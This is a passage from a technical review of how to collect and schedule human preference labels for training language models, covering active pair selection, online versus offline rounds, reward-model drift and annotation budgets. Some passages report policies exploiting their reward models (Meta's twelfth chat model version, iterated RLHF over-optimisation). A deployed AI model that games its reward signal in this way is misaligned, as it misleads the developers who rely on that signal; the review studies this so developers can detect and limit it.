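Most of the policy gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. Without that benchmark, the average gains are +0.083 for DRTS, +0.067 for DeltaUCB and +0.036 for random pairs, so the gap-based methods are still ahead, but by less.

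The table may overstate the gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB as well, because the team tuned the active methods' settings on the same benchmarks. In a test of how much results varied between runs, policy gains averaged +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB. Their reward-model gains averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random selection's single result. The evidence for their advantage is therefore much stronger for DPO than for reward models.

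### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the explanation is that 30 unequal models produce much larger gaps than eight samples from one model, and looking for large gaps doesn't help much if all the available responses are good. Melikidze and colleagues tested this by running DRTS with different pools. The policy gain was +0.112 with all 30 models, but only +0.017 with the 15 largest, which was no better than the bandit methods. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave +0.090 with a third of the responses.

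However, large gaps can also be useful when a single model writes all the responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt from one model and scored them with a reward model. They selected seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, or 84 policies in total.

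Pairs with a small gap between the two responses did poorly. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one that was one standard deviation above it gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.6% on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 48.2% when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the average.

Pairing the best response with the worst creates the largest possible gap, but it gave a win rate about three points lower, and the training loss suggested overfitting. The team recommends using the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding the very worst responses may matter more than choosing one at an exact position in the distribution.

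This experiment shows which gaps are useful but not how to find them with few human comparisons. Finding the best of 200 responses would take 199 comparisons per prompt.

The more important difference is probably what the margin measures. Yang and colleagues used the policy's own margin, which reflects what the policy has already learned from DPO. If the policy already gives A a much higher reward than B, and the annotator agrees, the label changes the policy very little. Xiao and colleagues used a separate reward model to measure the gap. A pair can have a large gap under the reward model but a margin near zero under the policy, which means one response is clearly better but the policy hasn't learned this yet.

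The results are therefore compatible. The best pairs for DPO may be those with a large gap according to a good reward model and a small margin according to the policy. None of these experiments selected pairs on both criteria, so this is a guess.

The best pair to label also depends on whether the labels will be used for DPO or to train a reward model. DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred response, so it benefits when that response is good and the other is clearly worse. A reward model has to rank many responses that the policy might write, including pairs of similar quality. Zhao and Jun point out that a reward model that always identifies the best of three responses may still be unable to tell the second from the third. If every training pair contrasts a very good response with a very bad one, the model learns little about finer distinctions.

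### Large gaps without a judge

If large gaps are useful, the cheapest way to get them is to pair responses from a stronger and a weaker model and assume the stronger model's response is better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Even two poor responses can improve a strong model, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way.

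The first test of the idea used bold section headings, which are easy to count. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to favour answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. DPO had increased the feature that distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones, far beyond its level in either.

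Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training recipe. For Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, GPT-4o had judged responses to 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. The team used the same prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, but always labeled the response from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without judging any of the pairs. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. The method worked as long as the preferred responses were not much worse than the starting model's own. Above that level, the quality gap between the two responses mattered most.

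The weakness of this method is that the labels reflect every difference between the two models, including stylistic differences that people might not care about. The heading experiment shows how far DPO can exaggerate such a difference. The smaller model also occasionally writes the better answer, which makes the label wrong.

The Qwen pairs in Melikidze and colleagues' table use this method, and how well they worked depended on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that learn from the same kind of pairs, they produced smaller gains than random pairs: +0.098 compared with +0.123 for IPO, and +0.145 compared with +0.166 for SimPO.

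### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Fisher information, the measure behind D-optimal design, suggests a compromise between close pairs and large gaps, favouring pairs that differ in many ways but have no obvious winner. A plain-language summary of *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of the main experiment on this method, describes such pairs as neither too obvious nor too subtle.

In that experiment, from *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied the formula to the last layer of a small reward model and compared eight ways of choosing pairs. They used prompts from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round started with 500 random prompts and up to 45 pairs per prompt, from which the method being tested chose 125 to 1,000 pairs to label. An existing reward model labelled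 them.

Two versions of D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results. One considered only the new batch, and the other also considered the pairs already labelled. Always choosing the closest pairs, or always choosing those with the largest predicted margins, was less reliable. The team measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

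These results concern reward models, not the policies trained on them. The reward models were small networks that used fixed features from a language model, which makes the formula more accurate than it would be if the whole model were trained.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the methods choose two responses to different prompts. An annotator might have to judge whether a summary of one article is better than a summary of another. This raises the number of possible pairs among 500 prompts from thousands to millions and gave the methods far more variety, though the team limited each method to a random sample of 20,000 pairs. All eight methods needed fewer labels to reach the same quality, and the method that chooses the closest pairs improved most. Responses to different prompts usually differ in more ways, so fewer of the close pairs are near-duplicates.

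Comparing responses to different prompts may be much harder for people than for a simulated labeller. A reward model scores every response, so it can always rank a poem against a piece of tax advice. But training on comparisons within the same prompt doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so some of the labels in this experiment may have been arbitrary, even though they were consistent.

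The annotator also has to read two prompts instead of one. At the Google Cloud rate used earlier, comparing two 50-word summaries of the same 200-word post costs $0.66, and comparing summaries of two different posts costs $1.10. Comparing across posts would have to cut the number of labels by at least 40% to break even. If the prompts are 20-word questions with 300-word answers, the extra reading adds only about 3% to the cost.

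### Close pairs in a fixed list

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos provide evidence for labeling close pairs in a simpler setting, with 100 items and no language model. Each item has a hidden value, and a simulated judge compares two items at a time. The chance of a tie is one third when the two items are equally good and shrinks as the gap in value grows. The aim is to estimate all 100 values from as few comparisons as possible.

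Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. In each round, it pairs items whose outcome is most uncertain and drops pairs whose winner is already clear. It stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to give better estimates.

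After 2,500 comparisons, each item has appeared in about 50. A response in a training dataset usually appears in only one, so it has no running score to use for pairing. Swiss InfoGain is therefore better suited to ranking a fixed set of finished models than to choosing training pairs. For training, a reward model would have to predict the scores of new responses, and the savings would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

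Zhao and Jun's experiments are closer to normal reward-model training. Their method concentrates on pairs whose winner is still in doubt, and it needed fewer labels than earlier methods on real preference datasets. It also improved the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the responses the model picked from a larger set.

### When random selection does as well

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to combine DPO with active learning. Its method first picks the prompts where the policy's responses vary most, then selects the pairs with the largest margins under the policy for labelling. With models of about 1 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the labeller, it improved win rates by 1 to 6% on average.

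Muldrew and colleagues argue for large margins because the policy is often confidently wrong early in training, and correcting such a mistake produces a large update. If the policy gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the gradient with respect to the margin is 0.9 when the annotator disagrees and 0.1 when they agree. At the 63% agreement that Yang and colleagues measured for large margins, the average gradient would be 0.40, compared with 0.5 for a pair that the policy considers even. Large margins produce a larger average gradient only if the policy's predictions are wrong more than half the time. That error rate is more plausible at the start of training, when Muldrew and colleagues applied the method, than after the initial DPO training in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

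Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the same approach on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as labellers, on tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. With the same number of labels, active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and it was worse in one test with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

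Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. When Gemma 2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 points with one reward model and 12 with another, but with active selection its accuracy barely changed. Results varied widely across the random runs because only some of them collapsed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

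Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which selects pairs with large policy margins. Such pairs did worse than random pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The result from Oh and colleagues is therefore good evidence against that method, but it doesn't show that selecting for small margins, or for large gaps in a mixed pool, is useless. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

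Random pairs can also catch up with actively selected pairs when the training algorithm changes. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the policy gain from random pairs rose from +0.046 with DPO to +0.166 with SimPO, which was higher than any of the selection methods achieved with DPO. With SimPO, DRTS reached +0.181 and DeltaUCB +0.175, but repeated SimPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.015, so their advantages over random pairs may be noise. The active methods still needed fewer labels to get close to their best results, so they remain a good option for small budgets.

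Developers should therefore include random selection in any pilot and give it the same tuning as the active method. They should also check general abilities separately, because in Oh and colleagues' tests with a weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

### What could change with human labellers

All of these experiments used simulated labellers. Simulation matters more here than in experiments on the number of prompts, because the choice of pairs changes how difficult they are to label.

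People differ most from a perfectly consistent labeller on close pairs. If the true rewards differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 55% of annotators will choose the better response. Among 5,000 such pairs, people would mislabel about 2,250, while a labeller that always followed the true rewards would mislabel none. An experiment with such a labeller will therefore tend to overstate the value of close pairs.

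Close pairs may also take longer to judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned every pair the same cost, although some are harder for annotators. If annotators charge by the hour and both pairs have the same difference in features, an evenly matched pair gives less information per dollar than one on which 90% agree once it takes more than about 2.8 times as long to judge.

Guessing would reduce the advantage further. If annotators give up on 40% of the evenly matched pairs and choose at random, the information from each label falls to 0.6², or 36%, of its previous value, which equals the information from a label on the easy pair. If they guess on only 20% but take twice as long, the even pair gives slightly less information per hour than the easy one.

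A small predicted margin doesn't always mean a difficult choice, though. The policy's predictions in Yang and colleagues' experiment were only slightly better than chance, so some of the smallest-margin pairs probably had an obvious winner. A developer can check whether small-margin pairs are harder to label by recording how long annotators take and how often two of them agree at each level of predicted margin. Without those figures, it is hard to estimate how much money a developer saves by collecting fewer labels.

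Research on decision support has looked at the effort of each judgement more directly. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, designed a system that chooses which two options a person should compare next and stops when another question is no longer worth the effort. If two options are almost tied, choosing the worse one loses little, so the system can accept that loss instead of asking more questions. With a tolerated loss of 5%, this rule saved 11 to 36% of a limited budget of extra comparisons. These results also come from simulations. The paper cites an experiment with human participants, but that experiment tested sets of comparisons planned in advance, not chosen from earlier answers.

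Large-gap pairs avoid most of these problems. When one response scores 4.75 and the other 1.97, people should be able to choose quickly and with few mistakes. But an AI judge can also label such pairs cheaply, and picking the larger model's response costs nothing. Human labels may therefore add least on the pairs that work best for DPO. People's time is probably better spent on pairs where these cheaper methods disagree, or where the apparent winner might only be longer or more polished.

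## Experiments on timing across rounds

A developer who labels in rounds has to decide how often to retrain the models and how many labels to buy before each retraining. Frequent retraining may help because annotators see responses from an up-to-date policy, and because a method that selects pairs can use information from earlier labels. There is much more evidence about how often to retrain than about whether to spend the budget early or late.

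### Updating after every 64 labels

The largest reported gain from frequent updates comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 different prompts, with one comparison for each. A reward model simulated the human labeller. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and had been trained on real human feedback. It sampled its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are.

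The team compared four ways of using the same number of comparisons:

| Regime | Policy that writes the responses | When the models change | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The policy from the last retraining | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 labels | A random two of 16 responses |
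| Information-directed | The current policy | Every 64 labels | The two of 16 responses whose comparison is most uncertain |

The periodic regime trains a new reward model and a new policy each time, starting from the original models and using all the labels collected so far. This takes a lot of compute if it happens often. The two online regimes use less because they make only a small change to the existing models after each batch.

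Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The policy learns from a signal equal to the predicted chance that a response beats its rival, minus one half. If that chance is 0.7, training raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, both with a strength of 0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change the strengths to 0.25 upwards and 0.15 downwards.

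This stopped the collapse. A likely reason is that lowering the probability of one response shifts that probability to other text, which may be worse. Lowering the learning rate and returning to a policy saved before the collapse each gave weaker results than the nudge.

With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels produced the same win rate against the starting model as 200,000 labels in the offline regime. At $1 per comparison, that would save at least $180,000.

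Real annotators would find this schedule hard to follow. Reaching 20,000 labels takes about 310 batches of 64, and each batch depends on the one before. At the pace of Dubois and colleagues' paid annotators, 64 people working in parallel could finish a batch in about a minute, but all of them would have to be on call and wait while the models updated, which is not how labelling companies that deliver data weekly work.

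### Frequent updates or better pairs

The tenfold gain is from the first regime to the last, so it combines the effects of updating often and choosing pairs well. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from each, but the tenfold figure does not separate their contributions.

The two online regimes give the cleaner comparison, because they differ in little except how they choose the pair. The information-directed version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the chance that one response beats another. It picks the pair on which these estimates vary most. For example, if three networks gave estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a label would help to narrow the spread. There is no spread to narrow when all three estimates are 0.5, even though the pair is close. A method that used only the average estimate would treat the two pairs as equally uncertain.

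One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral" as the most informative. Picking two of 16 responses at random will often produce a pair like the first.

Melikidze and colleagues tested a similar rule, InfoMax, and found that it worked much better for reward models than for DPO. That is consistent with this result, because the labels here train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy.

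The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the two differ in more than timing. For each prompt, the offline policy trains on two random responses. The online policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, and on similar pairs from a second, unlabelled batch of prompts. This extra training requires more computation but no more labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from making better use of the reward model, which an offline method could also do.

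The periodic regime also can't show whether several rounds work better than one at small budgets. It first retrains after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels all the responses still come from the starting policy. A developer choosing between one round of 20,000 labels and four rounds of 5,000 would need a test with a shorter retraining period.

### How the 1,000-fold figure is calculated

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels with their method would match one billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. This figure comes from extending two fitted curves, not from a training run. Each curve has the form

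win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each regime. The win rate is 50% when n equals a. A larger b means that the remaining losses shrink faster as labels are added.

To find the gain, the team reads the win rate for a given number of labels from the information-directed curve, then finds how many labels the offline curve needs to reach it. Setting the two formulas equal gives

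gain = constant × n^(b_new/b_offline − 1)

A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels grows to 1,000 at one million if b for the new method is about 2.2 times b for the offline one. The gain at one million labels is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same starting point, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230, and 2.5 would give about 3,500.

The offline curve also has to be extrapolated to one billion labels, 5,000 times the largest number tested in the experiment. At $1 each, those labels would cost $1 billion.

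The form of the curve is another problem, because it assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If the starting model already answers a simple question correctly, a better model can only tie with it, and a tie counts as 50%. If a tenth of the prompts are like this, the win rate can never exceed 95%. The offline curve might also level off sooner, because all its labels concern responses from the starting policy. In that case, no number of offline labels would be enough to match the other win rate, and the gain would have no finite value. The tenfold gain was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain is too uncertain to use in planning a budget.

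### How often is often enough

Other experiments suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit with less frequent updates. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often the current policy replaced the one writing the responses. A fixed reward model chose the best and worst responses to each prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results on two chat benchmarks were as follows:

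| Policy writing the responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Never replaced | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Replaced every 10 training steps | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Replaced every 5 training steps | 78.7% | 58.5 |
| Replaced every step | 83.1% | 62.8 |

Replacing the policy every ten steps was almost as good as replacing it every step, and both were far better than never replacing it. Scores from a second judge, GPT-4o, mostly showed the same pattern, although the ten-step version's Arena-Hard score was clearly lower, at 43.0 compared with 50.4. In mathematics, where software checked the answers, replacing the policy every 100 steps worked about as well as the two fully online methods. Its accuracy on the Math500 test was 58.9%, compared with between 58% and 59% for those methods and 53.7% for offline training.

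These intervals don't translate directly into labelling rounds, because a fixed reward model scored every new response for free. The experiment therefore shows the value of fresh responses when good labels are always available. With human labels, each new set of responses would add to the cost.

Old responses also do more harm with some algorithms than with others. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested three reinforcement learning methods that learn from the scores of sampled responses. Average accuracy fell with all three when the number of updates from each set of responses rose from 4 to 16. Old responses may harm DPO less because its formula does not require the current policy to have generated them.

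*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested several rounds of human labelling on a fixed set of response pairs. An AI model first labelled the pairs, then people relabelled those that a reward model marked as doubtful. Each retraining of the reward model produced a better list of doubtful pairs for the next round. Spreading the human labels over several rounds instead of collecting them all at once improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 4.2%. Since the responses never changed, this gain came from better selection of pairs to relabel.

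Having people label 4% of the pairs per round was not clearly better than having them label 8%. Since every round takes computing time and another exchange with annotators, Xu and colleagues recommend dividing the budget into about two batches. In a run with five rounds of 4%, accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data rose from 75.0% to 87.6% over the first four rounds, and the fifth added 0.1 points. On summaries, the first round added 3.4 points and the fifth added 0.4.

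Shen and colleagues found stronger evidence for small batches when they tested eight ways to choose pairs for a reward model. Among batches of 125 to 1,000 labels, smaller ones gave better and more stable results with the two D-optimal methods, but the other six methods showed no clear trend. D-optimal selection uses the reward model's features and predictions, which improve with each retraining. The reward models were small enough to retrain on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, so frequent updates added little time.

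Batch size also changed the variety of prompts in this experiment, because each round began with 500 randomly drawn prompts. Collecting 4,000 labels would take 32 rounds with batches of 125 but only four with batches of 1,000, so the smaller batches could cover up to 4,000 different prompts and the larger ones at most 2,000. Greater variety probably explains some of the improvement, but if so, it should have helped the other methods too.

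Yang and colleagues got a better policy from three rounds of 5,000 labels each than from a single round using all 30,000 instructions. The three-round version left out the half of the pairs with the largest margins, and the team credits this selection for the improvement. The experiment shows that fewer labels can be enough, but it doesn't show that splitting them into rounds helped.

Together, these experiments support moving from one round to a few. The case for dozens or hundreds of rounds depends on getting labels quickly and using a method that can learn from small batches.

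### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model can become misleading as the policy changes, even if all its labels were correct. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones after that. If the starting policy never writes more than 200 words, people will prefer the longer answer in every comparison. A simple reward model will learn that longer is always better, and more labels on short answers would only reinforce this. The policy will then learn to write more than 300 words, even though people prefer shorter answers beyond that length.

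*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that training may miss the best policy, even with unlimited labels on the old responses, if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly.

Data from Meta shows how quickly this can happen with human labels. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a reward model on all the labels available at each of four dates in 2024, then tested it on every batch. These are the accuracies for conversations taken from existing chats, where guessing would give 50%:

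| Labels used for training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Up to November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Up to December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on responses collected less than a month later, then stayed about the same for the next two months. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the reward model scored 60.8% on its own batch and between 50% and 51.3% on later ones, which is little better than guessing.

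Changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop. Some responses came from a pool of different models or from rewriting prompts, and the product and its users were changing too. But a developer faces all these changes together, and labels from the new batch restored accuracy each time.

Conversations can also go out of date. In a test with real users, Nie and colleagues trained the same model on conversations with either its latest version or earlier ones. Training on the recent conversations increased use per active user by 10.6% and the share of users who engaged by 1.6%, relative to training on the older ones. Old conversations contain replies that the current model might never write, so they lead to situations that current users rarely reach.

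Fresh responses may be useful even without labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) took a reward model trained on old comparisons and adapted it to the policy's latest responses after each pass of training, without new labels. In a test of when a model should comply with or refuse a request, the policy improved faster than it did with a fixed reward model. Methods like this could allow more time between labelling rounds.

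### How far to train between rounds

A new round can correct a reward model's mistakes, but the policy may already have learned to exploit them. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model is an example. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a usual range of 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since aimed for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

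In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the same problem over four rounds of simulated labels. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with a small reward model and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the policy's true reward rose and then fell below zero as the policy moved further from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive over the same distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimisation remained.

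The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its original version in each round and keep only the improved reward model. When training continued from the latest policy, a policy that had exploited the reward model in an early round often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Partly returning to the earlier policy gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting repeats some computation, though the periodic regime in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also restarted the policy this way.

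Each extra round in this experiment also added labels, so the results show that four rounds of labels are better than one, but not that four rounds of 1,000 labels are better than a single round of 4,000.

### Keeping or discarding old labels

The same experiment compared three ways of training the reward model after several rounds. One used all the labels so far, one used only the newest batch, and one drew equally from every batch to make a set the size of one batch. Using all the labels clearly worked best. Drawing equally from every batch was only slightly better than using the newest batch alone, so most of the advantage of keeping old labels probably came from having more data.

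Suppose a developer with a fixed budget buys labels in four equal batches. Discarding the three older batches leaves only a quarter of the purchased labels for training and saves only computation.

Old labels can still do harm if they conflict with the new ones. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a similar choice for systems that learn how their surroundings behave and have to adapt when those surroundings change. The simplest version of the problem is to estimate a single number from n_old old measurements and n_new new ones. Each measurement has a variance of v, and the old ones are off by M on average. If the old average gets a weight of w and the new average gets the rest, the expected squared error is

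error = w² × (M² + v/n_old) + (1 − w)² × v/n_new

The error is smallest when

w = (v/n_new) / (M² + v/n_old + v/n_new)

With 3,000 old measurements, 1,000 new ones and v = 1, the formulas give these results, with errors in thousandths:

| Offset of old data (M) | Best weight on old data | Error, new data only | Error, all data weighted equally | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
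| 0.02 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 26% | 1.00 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 9% | 1.00 | 5.88 | 0.91 |

Pooling old and new data is much better than using new data alone if the offset is small, but worse once the offset exceeds about 0.04. Giving old data less weight is always at least as good as discarding it if the developer can estimate the offset.

A change in the policy does not by itself make old preference labels wrong. If people preferred response A to response B in September, they will probably still prefer it in December, even if the model no longer writes either one. The offset is therefore likely to be small for a reward model flexible enough to fit both old and new responses. Consistent with this, Meta's December reward model, trained on all four batches, did slightly better on the September batch than the September reward model had. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility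 between batches to keeping their annotation guidelines almost unchanged.

A developer who has rewritten the guidelines, or found that an earlier group of annotators favored longer responses, has more reason to give old labels less weight. The developer can test whether the old labels still help by training the reward model with and without them and comparing the two versions on held-out labels from the newest batch.

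### Spending early or late

The arguments for spending early and spending late both depend on the policy improving over time. Labels collected early improve the policy sooner, so annotators see better responses in every later round. Labels collected late are for responses closer to the finished model's, and the reward model has to score such responses correctly at the end of training.

Yang and colleagues tested this directly with the Llama 3 model from their experiments on small margins. They divided 30,000 instructions among three rounds in three different ways. PairRM was again the labeller, and PairRM and GPT-4 again judged the final models on AlpacaEval 2.0:

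| Schedule | Instructions in each round | Win rate, PairRM | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Equal | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The budget here is measured in instructions. The team's selection method normally sends only half of the pairs for labelling, so there may have been 15,000 labels instead of 30,000.

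The differences between schedules are too small to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that spending more in the early rounds is better. They reason that the quality of later data depends on the policy trained earlier. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the decreasing schedule's lead over the equal one under GPT-4 is about three prompts. Under PairRM, the equal schedule led by about one. Even the largest gap, 1.44 points between the decreasing and increasing schedules, is about 12 prompts. A win rate of 13% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much results vary between training runs.

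Both judges ranked the increasing schedule last, which is weak evidence against saving most of the budget for the end. This is surprising if fresh responses matter most, because only a sixth of the increasing schedule's instructions went to the starting policy, compared with half of the decreasing schedule's. The starting policy's responses may have been good enough to learn from because it had already had DPO training on 10,000 pairs, or the gap may be due to chance.

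The bandit schedules described earlier also increase from round to round, but they aim at low regret, which matters less with paid annotators.

Research on simulated robots and other control tasks offers arguments for and against collecting feedback early. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collects feedback often at the start of training and less often later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that feedback can start too early, because an untrained agent moves almost at random. Its attempts look much alike, so a teacher can convey little by comparing them. One solution is to let the agent practise varied behaviour before asking for any labels. Language models rarely have this problem, because they can write coherent answers before human feedback begins.

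Even a constant rate of labelling can give early attempts more labels than later ones. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes a system that stores every attempt and can choose any two for comparison. Early attempts are available for longer, so they appear in more comparisons. With 100 attempts, a pair that becomes available at the 11th attempt gets about nine times as many labels as one that becomes available at the 51st. The method therefore collects more of its labels late in training to even out the coverage. Language-model training usually compares newly written responses in each round, so this bias doesn't arise unless annotators are also given old responses.

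Equal rounds are a sensible default until someone repeats the comparison with larger differences between schedules and several training runs for each. A developer can adjust the plan by testing the current reward model on each new batch before training on it. If accuracy falls close to chance, as it did at Meta, the policy's responses or the users' prompts have moved beyond what the old labels cover, and it makes sense to keep a substantial part of the budget for later rounds. If accuracy barely falls, waiting for fresher responses is less useful, and the developer can buy the remaining labels in fewer, larger batches.

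## Studies of annotation depth

Under any schedule, a developer has to choose the annotation depth, or how much to spend on one item before moving to the next. Few studies compare spending more on each item with spending the same amount on new items, and most of those don't measure the quality of a trained language model.

### Preferences or true outcomes

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied how to divide a budget between cheap preferences and more expensive true outcomes. Content moderation is one of their examples. Two AI models each estimate how risky a post is, at no charge. A moderator can take a quick look and say which estimate seems closer, or investigate the post and establish its true risk. A preference costs 1 unit. A true outcome costs ρ units and includes the preference, because anyone who knows the true value can see which estimate was closer.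 The budget is therefore

budget = ρ × items with a true outcome + items with only a preference

The aim is to estimate a quantity, such as the average risk, as precisely as possible. Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), has four steps:

1. People establish the true outcome for every item in a pilot batch.
2. Software uses the pilot to predict the variance of the final estimate under each possible division of the budget, and picks the division with the lowest variance.
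3. It assigns each new item at random to a true outcome, a preference or no label. The probabilities can differ between items, so that informative ones get expensive labels more often.
4. It calculates an estimate from the true outcomes and corrects it with the cheaper data. If the investigated posts happen to have higher AI risk estimates than the rest, for example, the correction lowers the average.

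The best division depends on how much a preference adds to the AI estimates. Let s be the share of the remaining uncertainty that a preference removes. If every item has the same chance of each type of label, the variance that the budget can reduce is proportional to

s/(items with a preference or a true outcome) + (1 − s)/(items with a true outcome)

Dong and colleagues proved that the best plan includes preferences if ρ is greater than 1/s. If a preference removes a fifth of the uncertainty, for example, a true outcome must cost more than five times as much. With ρ = 50 and a budget of 10,000 units, the formula gives these divisions:

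| Uncertainty a preference removes | True outcomes | Preferences only | Equally precise number of true outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 195 | 250 | 207 |
| 20% | 190 | 500 | 222 |
| 50% | 179 | 1,050 | 312 |

Preferences can't replace true outcomes entirely. If the AI estimates are 10 and 14, a preference for 14 shows only that the true value is above 12. As the number of true outcomes falls towards zero, the second term of the formula grows without limit.

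PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than true outcomes alone, in simulations and in a test on online requests. The test estimated how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness, using average scores from five people as the true outcomes. The savings may be smaller in practice, because Dong and colleagues calculated the preferences from the human scores, which meant they were never wrong. They also left the pilot out of the budget, though it used true scores for 1,000 requests. Scoring the whole main sample would have taken 2,000.

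The method suits factual questions, where an expert can establish the answer, but doesn't apply to tone or style, where there is no correct answer apart from what people prefer.

### Expert time

In language-model training, an expert's check usually makes the choice between two responses more reliable. By the earlier calculation, a label that is right 70% of the time gives 0.12 bits about which response is better, and one that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53. If errors are random, a fact check that raises accuracy this much is worth up to 4.5 times the price of a quick label. It is worth even more if quick annotators share a weakness, such as trusting confident answers, because more quick labels would repeat the same mistake.

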